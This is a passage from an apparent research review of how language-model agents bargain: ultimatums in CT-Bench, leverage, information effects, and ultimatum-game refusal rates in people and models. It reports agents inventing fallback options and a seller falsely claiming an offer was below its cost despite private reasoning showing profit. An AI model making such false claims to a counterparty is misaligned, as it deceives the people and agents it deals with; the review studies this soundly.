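
The agents in CT-Bench chose their own tactics as the talks went on, so an agent may have issued an ultimatum because it was already winning. On board 53, for example, the red player held firm only after learning that the other side would pay 18.

The 7.4 points also need to be compared with what an independent agent gets without an ultimatum, since it should get good terms on a one-sided board anyway. The text gives no average for the independent side across all tactics and all six models. It does give one for GPT-4.1, from a test of hiding agents' positions from each other. With positions visible, as they normally are, GPT-4.1's independent side averaged 12.9 net points across all tactics.

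That is well above 7.4, but it doesn't show that ultimatums are counterproductive, because the lower figure combines six models that bargain differently. The average would be low if poor bargainers issued most of the ultimatums, even if each ultimatum helped, and strong bargainers' skill could likewise make ultimatums look more effective than they are. Comparing negotiations with and without an ultimatum within each model would remove this problem.

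The effect of speaking first is harder to separate from that of independence, because the red player opened every negotiation and was also the independent side on every one-sided board. On the other boards, where independence gave it no advantage, it still won about 60% of the negotiated points. If the players' promises add up to 20 points, a 60% share means receiving 12 and giving 8, for a net gain of 4, which would account for more than half of the 7.4 points. The text doesn't report how large the promises typically were, so the contribution could be larger or smaller.

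*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) suggests that who makes the first offer affects the price language models agree on. Its agents haggled over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer opened than when the seller did. To separate the effect of opening from the effect of independence, CT-Bench would need one-sided games in which the dependent side opens.

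*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain with institutions on a user's behalf, assigns the institution a tactic in each situation. Some tactics changed only the institution's language, not its schedule of concessions. Urgent language had almost no effect on how often the agents committed breaches such as disclosing sensitive information. Stonewalling, which the benchmark classes as an economic tactic, lowered the agents' success rate by 9 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 models did worse.

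An ultimatum usually combines a way of talking with a refusal to move, and CT-Bench can't separate the two. The independent side may have done well because it called its terms final, or because it stopped making concessions, which it could have done politely.

### Small demands between identical agents

The 20-point cap on payments made the ultimatums in CT-Bench fairly mild. Wyse and colleagues set the cap so that no player could end with a negative score. On board 53, even a demand for the full 20 points would have left the dependent side with 55 of the 70 surplus points.

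In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the theoretical solution gives the responder nothing. An agent's willingness to give up 18 points and keep 57 is little evidence of how it would respond to an offer that left it with 5. Without the cap, the independent side could have asked for 60 or 70 points, which might have made its average gain much higher or led its partners to start refusing.

Self-play is another reason for caution. When both agents run on the same model, the outcome depends on how readily that model concedes as well as how firmly it makes demands. GPT-4.1's success on board 53 depended on its opponent announcing its own limit. Wyse and colleagues paired different models only on mutually dependent boards, so they never tested the independent side's ultimatums on a different model.

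All six models date from 2025 and are no longer the most capable. A newer model in the dependent position might notice that the independent side also gains from the deal, and one in the independent position might better judge what its chips are worth.

The main results do not seem to be due to sampling noise. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, the scores varied about twice as much between boards as between repeats of the same board, and the ranking of the contract types did not change. That check covered final scores and how often both players finished, but not the averages for each tactic. The text also does not report how many ultimatums the 7.4-point figure is based on.

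### From promised points to final scores

On 39% of one-sided boards with points contracts, only one player was due to receive any points, a result that Wyse and colleagues call "winner takes all." The rate was 74% for the two Qwen models and averaged about 21% for the other four, with each of those four weighted equally.

A lopsided contract can still be a poor deal for the side it favors, because helping means giving up chips. An independent agent that gains 7.4 net points and gives up one chip is 2.4 points better off than if it had played alone. If it gives up two chips and gets none in return, it is 2.6 points worse off.

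In one negotiation on a one-sided board, an agent running on Haiku 4.5 first demanded 18 points, then came down in steps to a deal in which it would receive 13 and pay 10. If this agent was the independent side, it would finish with 68 points after giving up one chip, less than the 70 it would have had without signing. If it signed and then declined to help, it would finish with 60, because it would still owe 10 points for reaching its own goal, while its partner would be unable to finish and would owe nothing.

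The independent side collects only if its partner reaches the goal, which hardly ever happened with GPT-4.1. In the main version of the game, GPT-4.1 agreed to every points contract, but both players reached the goal in only 46% of its games. Boards where both players are independent make up 25% of the total. GPT-4.1's scores on the mutually dependent boards suggest that both players finished in about 90% of those games, which adds another 23%. These two groups account for all the games that both players finished, leaving practically none for the one-sided boards.

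GPT-4.1's independent side was therefore very good at getting promises that its partner could never keep. Qwen-3-30B shows a similar pattern. In games with points contracts, both of its players finished 28% of the time, barely more than the share of boards on which neither needed help.

The deal on board 53 may have failed in the same way. If the red player had handed over the chip and collected its 18 points, both players would have scored more than they could without trading. That outcome never occurred in GPT-4.1's one-sided games with a points contract in the main version of the game, but it occurred in 7% of them in the version where players swapped chips immediately. Wyse and colleagues do not specify which version the transcript comes from.

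Llama Maverick had the opposite problem. With points contracts, both of its players reached the goal in 99% of games, so its dependent side almost always got the help it needed. But both players beat their no-trade scores in only 20% of the one-sided games. In most of the rest, the independent side helped its partner finish and gained nothing.

The table shows how often both players beat their no-trade scores on one-sided boards, averaged over the six models.

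| Contract | Players promise to pay for each other's moves | Players swap chips immediately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Points | 10% | 26% |
| Coded tile contract | 6% | 17% |
| Natural-language tile contract | 9% | 13% |

Points contracts did best in both versions, but at least one player still ended up no better off than without trading in about three-quarters of the games or more. Llama Scout and Llama Maverick had the highest individual success rates, at 47% and 45%, when they had points contracts and could swap chips immediately. These two models were the least inclined to argue from the other side's dependence. They also traded more than twice as much as any other model, which probably helped their dependent players finish but also led to more trades that did not benefit them.

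Coded tile contracts raised the dependent side's average score by 68% compared with games without a contract, but did not significantly change the independent side's score. On one-sided boards, 49% of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of the other's moves.

An equal exchange of this kind can leave the independent side no better or worse off. If each player covers one of the other's moves and both take the shortest route, each spends six chips and finishes with 70 points. The dependent side gets the whole surplus, as the outside-option principle predicts.

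The independent side could do better by having its partner supply the chips for more of its moves, but only if it changed its route. Its own path crosses red squares, and its partner has only blue chips and a couple of green ones. It would have to find a path across blue squares and then negotiate for those specific squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to plan the contract and the new route together and fell back on balanced agreements. In a points contract, the same agents could ask for more points without looking at the board.

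## Whether agents recognise and use a stronger position

An agent that can reach its goal alone can't judge how much to ask for its help unless it knows how badly the other side needs that help. In CT-Bench, each agent's instructions normally provide this information by listing the other player's best route and the chips it requires. Wyse and colleagues also tested copies of GPT-4.1 that couldn't see each other's position, goal, chips or best route during the contract talks.

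The independent side averaged 12.9 net points when the information was visible and 5.1 when it was hidden. The drop removes nearly all of its gain from helping, because it loses 5 points for each chip it gives up. If its partner needs one chip and then finishes, a contract for 12.9 net points leaves the independent side 7.9 points ahead, while a contract for 5.1 leaves it 0.1 points ahead. If its partner needs two chips, the first contract leaves it 2.9 points ahead and the second leaves it 4.9 points behind.

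Wyse and colleagues' explanation is that an independent agent can demand more from a more dependent partner when it sees the partner's situation. But hiding the information also kept the dependent agent from learning that its partner could finish alone. A dependent agent that thinks its partner may need help too has good reason to hold out for more even terms. Hiding only one player's situation at a time would separate these explanations. The software can do this, but the published test hid both players' situations.

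The independent side also negotiated slightly better tile contracts when it could see its partner's situation. Its partner then promised to cover 0.45 more tiles than the independent side covered in return, compared with 0.2 more when the information was hidden. This difference could easily be due to chance.

On mutually dependent boards, the agents agreed to equal payments in 70% of points contracts when the information was visible and 75% when it was hidden. For coded tile contracts, the rates were 70% and 95%. These differences are not statistically significant either. If they are real, agents bargain harder when they know their partner needs them, even though they need their partner just as much.

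An agent can also know about its partner's weakness and not mention it. All six models had the same information, but the two Llama models argued from the other side's dependence only about a third as often as the other four. The 54% rate among those four looks too high for all of these arguments to have been honest. Only half of the boards had one-sided dependence, so if the rate covers all 80 boards evenly, agents must have made some of these arguments where neither player needed the other more. But the category also includes claims that the speaker's help is worth more, which could be true on some of those boards.

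### A house sale in which leverage barely moved the price

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of each side's position in *LLM Rationalis?* and got a very different result. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated the sale of a house against a copy of itself. The seller could not accept less than $225,000 and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000, so a deal was always possible.

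The researchers made a position stronger or weaker by changing the story in an agent's instructions. A strong seller had a house in very high demand, a serious prospective buyer and no urgency. A weak seller wanted to sell at almost any cost during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, a spouse pressing to move and no alternative house. A strong position therefore always combined a good fallback with low time pressure, and a weak one had the reverse.

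Each model negotiated in six combinations of these positions, with and without a description of the house and the recent sale prices of three similar houses. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars. Where a column names only one side, the other side's position was neutral.

| Model | House details | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Both weak | Both strong |
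|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230 | 233.8 | 233.8 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 232.5 | 232.5 | 231 | 235 | 231 | 235 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 227.5 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 226.3 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 | 225 | 225 |
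| o4-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Checking both predictions for each model, with and without the house details, gives 16 comparisons. The median price stayed the same in 11 of them, moved in the expected direction in two and moved in the opposite direction in three. The largest change was in the opposite direction. With the details, o4-mini sold the house for $226,300 from a strong position and $235,000 from a weak one.

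Most of the models tended to settle at one end of the price range. GPT-4o-mini almost always settled at the seller's minimum, and GPT-4.1-nano usually settled at or near the buyer's maximum. Shah and colleagues give different figures in their text and table for how often these two models reached the limits, but the pattern is clear in both. The details of the house affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than either side's position did. Adding them raised its median price by $5,000 to $8,800, while its prices across the six combinations differed by at most $3,800.

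The models' concessions did not vary consistently with leverage. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it was in the strong position. GPT-4.1-nano conceded less steadily from a strong position than from a weak one when it had the house details, but more steadily when it did not.

Human negotiators in the ordinary version of this sale settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits. Shah and colleagues describe people as better at adapting to power differences, but they had no human results for the six combinations, so people might have ignored these stories too.

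### Why the two experiments disagree

In Colored Trails, an agent can calculate what each side would score without a deal. The house sellers and buyers had only a written description of their alternatives. The strong seller's other prospect had not made an offer, and the strong buyer's alternatives had no exact prices. Both sides also kept the same price limits in every combination.

Under the outside-option principle, an agent could reasonably ignore such a vague alternative, but it should have taken time pressure into account, since bargaining theory predicts worse terms for the side in a hurry.

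The instructions also gave strong and weak buyers the same target price of $225,000, which was the seller's minimum. Shah and colleagues treat buyers' tendency to open at $225,000 as a failure to respond to leverage, but these buyers may have been aiming for their target regardless of the story.

Each agent's story was also private, so a strong seller had to convince the buyer that it could wait. The hidden version of CT-Bench is a closer comparison than the normal one, and GPT-4.1's advantage was much smaller there. Wyse and colleagues also used a larger model and told it to be selfish, while Shah and colleagues gave smaller models a price limit and asked them to negotiate.

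*When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that models respond to a stronger position when both sides can see it as a number. The researchers told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with delay. An agent with a patience of 0.9 kept 90% of a deal's value if the deal came one round later, while an agent with a patience of 0.4 kept only 40%. Buyers got about 40% of the surplus when they were the less patient side and 71% when the sellers were. Theory predicts 13% and 91%, so the buyers' share changed in the right direction but by less than half the predicted amount.

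### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent with accurate information about its counterpart does not necessarily profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and read the agents' reasoning to see what the agents believed.

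The informed agents understood their counterparts well. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the preferences that informed buyers had attributed to sellers were correct. A preference counted as correct if it named one of the seller's five most important features and the right direction.

Yet informing only the seller helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal, the buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the seller clearly didn't gain the expected advantage.

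The share of talks that ended in an impasse also rose, from 13% to 22%. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's other experiment, the seller's information would have helped neither side. With each impasse counted as 0, that information leaves the buyer's average almost unchanged at 0.56 and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

Cosentino and colleagues traced the problem to how the sellers made concessions. Sellers moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted but often got nothing valuable in return. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price was much more closely related to the first price either side proposed than to how much the agents cared about price.

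The informed sellers' instructions called the buyer's critical needs "YOUR leverage" and told the sellers to offer just enough to be accepted. But the general instructions also stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth taking. A seller that followed this advice would have been easy to pressure. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the impasse rate from 13% to 20%.

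In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller still helped the buyer, by 0.070. The seller lost 0.016, which is small enough to be noise, and the rate of impasse barely changed.

Neither agent in these talks had a strong fallback, because the researchers set each one's walk-away point at the value of its worst possible contract. Almost any deal was better than none for both sides. The experiment shows that agents can waste an advantage in information, but an agent with a good fallback might be less willing to make concessions for nothing.

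### How exact information leads to harder demands

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found newer models that used what they knew about the other side, sometimes too aggressively. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of trading. In each, they compared how the models behaved when given exact information about the other side's values and when given a rougher hint.

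One of their experiments included an ultimatum game, though it was called something else. A seller and a buyer negotiated a price with a limit of two messages, so one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse it. When the agents knew only that some price would benefit both, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer kept 69% of the surplus in completed deals. When both agents knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value, those sellers kept 97%. When the buyer made the offer, the same change in information reduced the seller's share from 27% to 0.4%.

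That is almost exactly the textbook solution, in which the responder gets nothing. The agents' fallbacks were the same throughout, so the extra information was valuable because the proposer learned from it how little the responder would have to accept.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave the seller exact information about the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only its own value. When the seller made the only offer, its average gain was higher than with the rough hint for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the seller could only accept or reject it and had little use for the information, and its gain was unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

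Longer talks gave agents a chance to wait for the last offer. With a limit of six messages, the fifth was the last that could contain a proposal. GPT-5.1 agents made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations when they had exact information, and in five of 30 when they had the rough hint. The agent demanded more than in its previous proposal in 13 of those 17 cases with exact information and two of the five with the hint. The comparison is imperfect because exact information also changed which negotiations lasted that long, but the agents do appear to have been using their right to make the final offer.

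Harder demands did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one item. Each buyer submitted one final bid and each seller one final asking price, all at the same time. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and the matching stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

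A price that nobody can revise is much like an ultimatum, and here both sides issued one at the same time. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If the seller asks 70 because it knows the buyer can afford it, and the buyer bids 50 because it knows the seller would still profit, no trade happens and they lose a combined gain of 40.

Agents that knew everyone's exact values and costs lost many trades by asking for too much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when it knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, and 64.1% when it knew the exact figures. xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact information, though some of the losses were small. The matched pairs could have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded, so the agents had almost no trouble finding the right partners.

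The problem was worst in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large profit. In those markets, exact information reduced the number of completed trades for nine models and did not change it for the tenth. A larger surplus gives an agent more room to make demands, but a refusal also forfeits more profit.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other, and exact information lowered auction gains in all six pairings, by between 5 and 15 percentage points, so self-play does not explain these losses. However, they ran the models at low reasoning effort, and the same models might bid more sensibly with more reasoning.

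When the researchers gave exact information to only one side of the auction, that side's share of the gains rose in all four models. The opposite happened to Cosentino and colleagues' informed car sellers. The auction agents were newer, knew exact values instead of a ranked list, and only had to choose one price. The car sellers had to decide over many turns which of ten terms to concede and what to demand in exchange.

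Exact information was more useful when the agents had to work out what to trade. In an exchange of two kinds of goods, it raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86%, because its agents found better trades. GPT-6 Sol had already achieved 98% with the rough hint. With exact values, its share fell to 91%, and its agents made more counteroffers that took a larger share of a smaller total. In one group of markets, the agent with more room to make such counteroffers gained 11 percentage points, while its partner lost about 23. With ten kinds of goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models.

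### Invented fallbacks

An agent with no good alternative can still claim to have one. In the ordinary version of Shah and colleagues' house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5% of the time, compared with 3% for people. In the six combinations of stronger and weaker positions, models did this more often when they had no details about the house. A language model judged which alternatives were invented, and it agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the small gap between models and people may be due to labelling errors.

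A false claim can also be a mistake. The dependent agent on board 24 said it could finish alone just after admitting that it was missing two red chips. A bluffing agent would have had little reason to admit that. The agent also misread the colors of several squares during the talks, so it may well have believed its claim.

One agent could have checked its partner's claim against its own instructions but believed it anyway. Even agents with full information about each other may accept a confident claim that contradicts that information.

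Erdogan and colleagues published a negotiation in which a false claim seems less like an honest mistake. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 bargained with a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had noted that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6 and that it should push for more.

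The buyer took the claim as evidence that the seller's cost was above 25. It raised its offer to 26 and said this was the very best it could do and that it would otherwise have to walk away. The seller had the last message and could have accepted the offer for a profit of 3.6. Instead, it falsely repeated that the offer was below its cost and refused, so both agents got nothing.

Erdogan and colleagues caution that this example does not prove the seller intended to deceive. The false claim brought the seller a better offer, but it lost the benefit by continuing to act as if the claim were true. The buyer's ultimatum failed even though accepting it would have been better for both sides. A buyer in that position cannot tell whether the seller is really unable to accept.

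### Can a stronger model make up for a weaker position?

More capable models generally get better terms. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over a treaty or chose which public projects to fund. As models became more capable, the agents created more value together, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones. The paper reports that the change from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of current frontier models.

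To judge whether ability can make up for a weak position, we need to measure both effects on the same scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does this for patience but not for fallbacks, because every agent got zero if the talks failed. The buyer got 35% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52% when they swapped roles. The stronger model got the larger share in both roles, and swapping the models changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points.

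In the same set of negotiations, the buyer's share was about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side and 67% when the seller was. This difference of roughly 40 points is more than twice the effect of swapping the models, so a better model would have made up for only part of a serious disadvantage in patience.

GPT-5.2 seems to have earned its better terms partly by holding out. Negotiations averaged 2.46 rounds when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.03 when the roles were reversed. As the seller, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931, while GPT-5-mini made $680.

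The buyer's share also depended on which company made the model. When copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These splits changed when the companies' best models faced each other. Gemini-3-Pro, which had split the surplus almost evenly with a copy of itself, got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although it was in the top group of models for general ability. Reversing the roles in these pairings moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model.

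Patience explained about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share. The paper's headline figure for patience is 90%, but that is a percentage of the variation that all the factors in the analysis explained together, which was only about 15% of the total. The model's capability level accounted for 8% of the explained variation. The analysis did not include the model's provider as a separate factor.

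An agent's owner can also give it instructions that misstate its patience. In theory, appearing more patient should bring better terms. For sellers whose true patience was 0.9, stating the true value worked best on average with all nine models. But with five of the nine, buyers did better when their instructions understated their patience. The other agent was also told the stated value, so an owner can't predict the effect of changing it without testing both sides.

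A capable agent may still be unwilling to risk refusal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs that update their estimates as they learn more. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often refused them. The language models tended to make more conservative offers. A good fallback makes it worthwhile to risk more refusals, so a language model that always plays safe may not take advantage of one.

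Capability makes the clearest difference to whether an agent rejects deals worse than its fallback. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents were instructed to reject any contract that would lose money, since they would get zero by refusing. Among the least capable group of models, 19% of negotiations still ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36%.

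A model can try to accept a losing offer even after working out that it should reject it. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 13 of the 180 talks in which it lacked exact information about the other side. In 11 of those cases, it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. One buyer valued an item at 41.4, calculated that it would lose 13.6 by paying 55, wrote that it should reject the offer and then tried to accept it, but the experiment's software blocked the trade. In the 90 talks in which it had exact information, Sonnet 5 never tried to accept a losing offer.

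## Whether the other agent gives in

Only experiments can show how often the other side refuses an ultimatum. People often turn down offers that are better than what they would get without a deal, and language models differ so much that one would accept an ultimatum that another would almost certainly refuse.

### How often people refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and economists have repeated it many times since. In meta-analyses cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the money on average, and the most common offer is an even split.

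It is less clear how generous a proposer needs to be. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites two sets of results that suggest different answers. In one, the smallest share people would accept averaged about 33% of the money. In the other, 81% of people accepted splits as unequal as 85–15, and responders accepted 91% of offers overall.

Suppose two people are dividing 100, neither has a fallback, and the responder is certain to accept an even split. A proposer who tries to keep 85 instead comes out ahead on average only if fewer than 41% of responders (35/85) refuse. If 19% refuse, the proposer earns about 69 on average, compared with 50 from an even split. If most responders refuse anything below about 33, the proposer earns less than 50 on average.

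Smaller demands are less likely to be refused, but it also takes fewer refusals to make them a losing strategy. In Colored Trails, a mutually dependent agent that insists on 8 extra points leaves its partner with 44% of the total. Few people would turn that down, but even a low refusal rate would cancel out the agent's gain.

### Why a responder turns down money

Someone who refuses an offer that beats their fallback must care about more than their own payoff. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a model in which people also dislike getting less than others. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same model to AI responders.

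If the total is T and the responder gets y, the proposer gets T − y, which is T − 2y more than the responder. The offer is worth

y − α(T − 2y)

to the responder, where α measures how much each point of disadvantage bothers them. If neither player has a fallback, refusing leaves both with nothing. There is then no gap between them, so refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

y/T ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

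A responder with an α of 0, meaning no dislike of inequality, accepts any offer. With an α of 1, it accepts only offers of at least a third of the total, close to the 33% average. A higher α raises this minimum further, but never above half.

When only the proposer has a fallback, refusing no longer leaves the players equal, so the responder accepts lower offers. Suppose the responder has an α of 1 and the total is 140 points. If neither side has a fallback, the responder refuses anything below about 47 points. If the proposer has a fallback of 70, refusing still leaves the responder with nothing but puts the proposer 70 points ahead, and the responder's minimum falls to about 23 points. An offer of 30 would therefore fail under mutual dependence and succeed under one-sided dependence, although the responder's fallback is 0 in both cases.

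If responders behaved like this, an independent agent would not only lose less from a refusal but also meet fewer of them.

The model could also explain why agents in Colored Trails would accept the demands they faced. On a mutually dependent board, even a demand for the maximum 20 points leaves the responder with 50 and the other player with 90. Only a responder with an α above 1.25 would rather have nothing.

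People may also refuse on principle. *Social preferences or moral concerns* allows for "universalization reasoning", which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Adding this motive raises the study's predicted average minimum from 1% to 3% of the money. Both figures are far below 33%, partly because responders in the study's second set of results accepted such unequal splits.

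### When people have fallbacks

In *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) varied both players' fallbacks and found that refusals became more likely when the fallbacks were far apart. Neither pure self-interest nor a dislike of inequality predicted the players' behavior well. Experiments with human players therefore do not support the prediction that a proposer who depends less on a deal meets fewer refusals.

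Harsher offers probably caused some of those refusals. Proposers demanded more as their own fallback rose, though in the textbook game a proposer's fallback doesn't affect the offer. Responders also demanded more as their own fallback rose.

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues conclude that both sides applied fairness rules inconsistently and in their own favor. With 140 points to divide, the independent side gets 70 if there is no deal, and the dependent side gets nothing. Splitting only the 70-point surplus equally leaves the dependent side with 35, while splitting the whole total equally gives it 70, and each side can call the split it prefers fair.

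The players' choices fit this explanation. Proposers offered even splits significantly less often when either player's fallback was at its highest. The share of responders who insisted on an even split did not change significantly in any comparison.

Disagreements of this kind can be frequent and lasting. In Knez and Camerer's (1995) *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, each proposer offered a division of $10 to two responders at once. One responder would get $2 after refusing, and the other $4. Responders refused about half of the offers, more than in similar experiments, and the rate stayed high over five rounds.

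The players seem to have disagreed about what they were dividing. A responder who keeps $4 by refusing might think only the other $6 is negotiable and expect $7, the $4 plus half of the rest, while the proposer thinks $5 each is plainly fair. This responder also loses only $1 by turning down $5. About half of the responders demanded more when they knew that the other responder's offer was higher, so the chance of refusal depended partly on someone else's deal.

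A refusal rate of 50% would be tolerable for the independent agent on board 53 but ruinous for its dependent partner.

### The lowest offers language models accept

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models on the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models chose how much to offer as proposers and stated the lowest share they would accept as responders. The researchers repeated each combination of model, sum and type of player 50 times. A refusal always left both players with nothing, so the models depended on each other.

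| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

GPT-5 mini comes very close to the textbook responder, which accepts any offer above zero. Mistral 7B requires nearly half, which is more than the average person requires in either set of human results. A proposer that tries to keep 80% would usually succeed with GPT-5 mini and fail with Mistral 7B.

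Each model's average offer is higher than its own average minimum, so most offers would succeed if two copies of the same model played each other. But if GPT-5 mini made its average offer of 7.5% to Mistral 7B, the talks would end without a deal. Self-play experiments, such as most of those in CT-Bench, may therefore understate how often an ultimatum fails against a different model.

Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and Araujo and Uhlig ran all but GPT-5 mini on a laptop. The closest test of newer models is Erdogan and colleagues' two-message price negotiation. When GPT-5.1 buyers with exact information made a deal, they settled for almost nothing, much as GPT-5 mini would.

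### Stakes and opponents

The textbook solution is the same for $10 as for $10,000, but some models set a very different minimum share they will accept when the stakes are higher. In the trends Araujo and Uhlig fitted to each model's answers, the DeepSeek model's minimum fell from about 24% at $10 to 4% at $10,000, and Gemma's fell from 20% to 3%. The minimums for GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B barely changed with the stakes.

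When the two Llama models played for themselves against another AI, raising the stakes from $10 to $10,000 had opposite effects on the minimum share they would accept. The larger model's minimum rose from about 2% to 53%, while the smaller model's fell from about 23% to zero. An ultimatum that worked on the larger Llama in a small deal could therefore fail in a large one.

The type of player also mattered. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. When a person was on either side, the smaller Llama would generally accept no less than half. The larger Llama's minimum was below 10% in those cases, whatever the sum. The payoffs were identical in every version, so an agent can't predict whether its counterpart will refuse just by knowing what the counterpart stands to lose.

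These minimums are also only what the models stated in advance. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* instead infers a minimum from behavior, using the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time when each situation is repeated 100 times. The totals to be split range from 2 to 10 in whole units, so the result can be coarse. When the total is 2, for example, the only split that gives both players anything is 1–1.

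With the minimum defined this way, the responder could still refuse it almost 50% of the time. The independent agent on board 53 could take that risk, but a mutually dependent agent with no fallback would need an offer that the responder accepts about nine times in ten, which could be considerably more generous.

Steering a model toward an emotion can also change how often it refuses the same offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a range of offers below half and asked for a one-word reply, accept or reject. When the researchers steered the models toward sadness or disgust, most refused more often, as sad or disgusted people do. An insulting ultimatum might have a similar effect, but the experiment steered the models directly and did not test the wording of offers.

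*Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the models may follow the human pattern because their training data describes the results of this widely studied game. Araujo and Uhlig considered the same possibility but found little sign in their models' explanations that they were copying published experiments. If familiarity plays a part, a model that refuses unfair offers in the ultimatum game might still accept them in an ordinary contract negotiation.

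### Proposers that give away too much

Several models were so cautious as proposers that they offered more than half. The smaller Llama offered 68% on average, almost twice the minimum it would accept as a responder. With $10 to split, the larger Llama offered more than 90% when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering only about 20% when it advised a person on the same decision.

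The models' usual explanation for such generous offers was that they would avoid refusal. When a person had $10 to divide with an AI, Mistral 7B advised keeping $1 and giving the AI $9. Some explanations misused game theory, for example by calling a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

Araujo and Uhlig estimated the earnings lost to this caution by assuming that an AI responder would accept the same minimum as the proposer's own model. Under this assumption, the larger Llama gave up 96% of what it could have earned when playing for itself against another AI, while GPT-5 mini gave up less than 8%.

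GPT-5 mini's approach would be riskier with people. When it played for itself, it offered them about 18% of $10, but Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person wants 25%.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from training models to be helpful and polite, though they did not test this. Such generosity is especially wasteful for an independent agent, which has the least reason to make concessions for the sake of certainty.

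### Toughness and the number of deals

In longer talks, a responder can make a counteroffer, ask for reasons or wait, as well as accept or refuse. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's manner affects such talks, using the competition that Inject+Voss took part in. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

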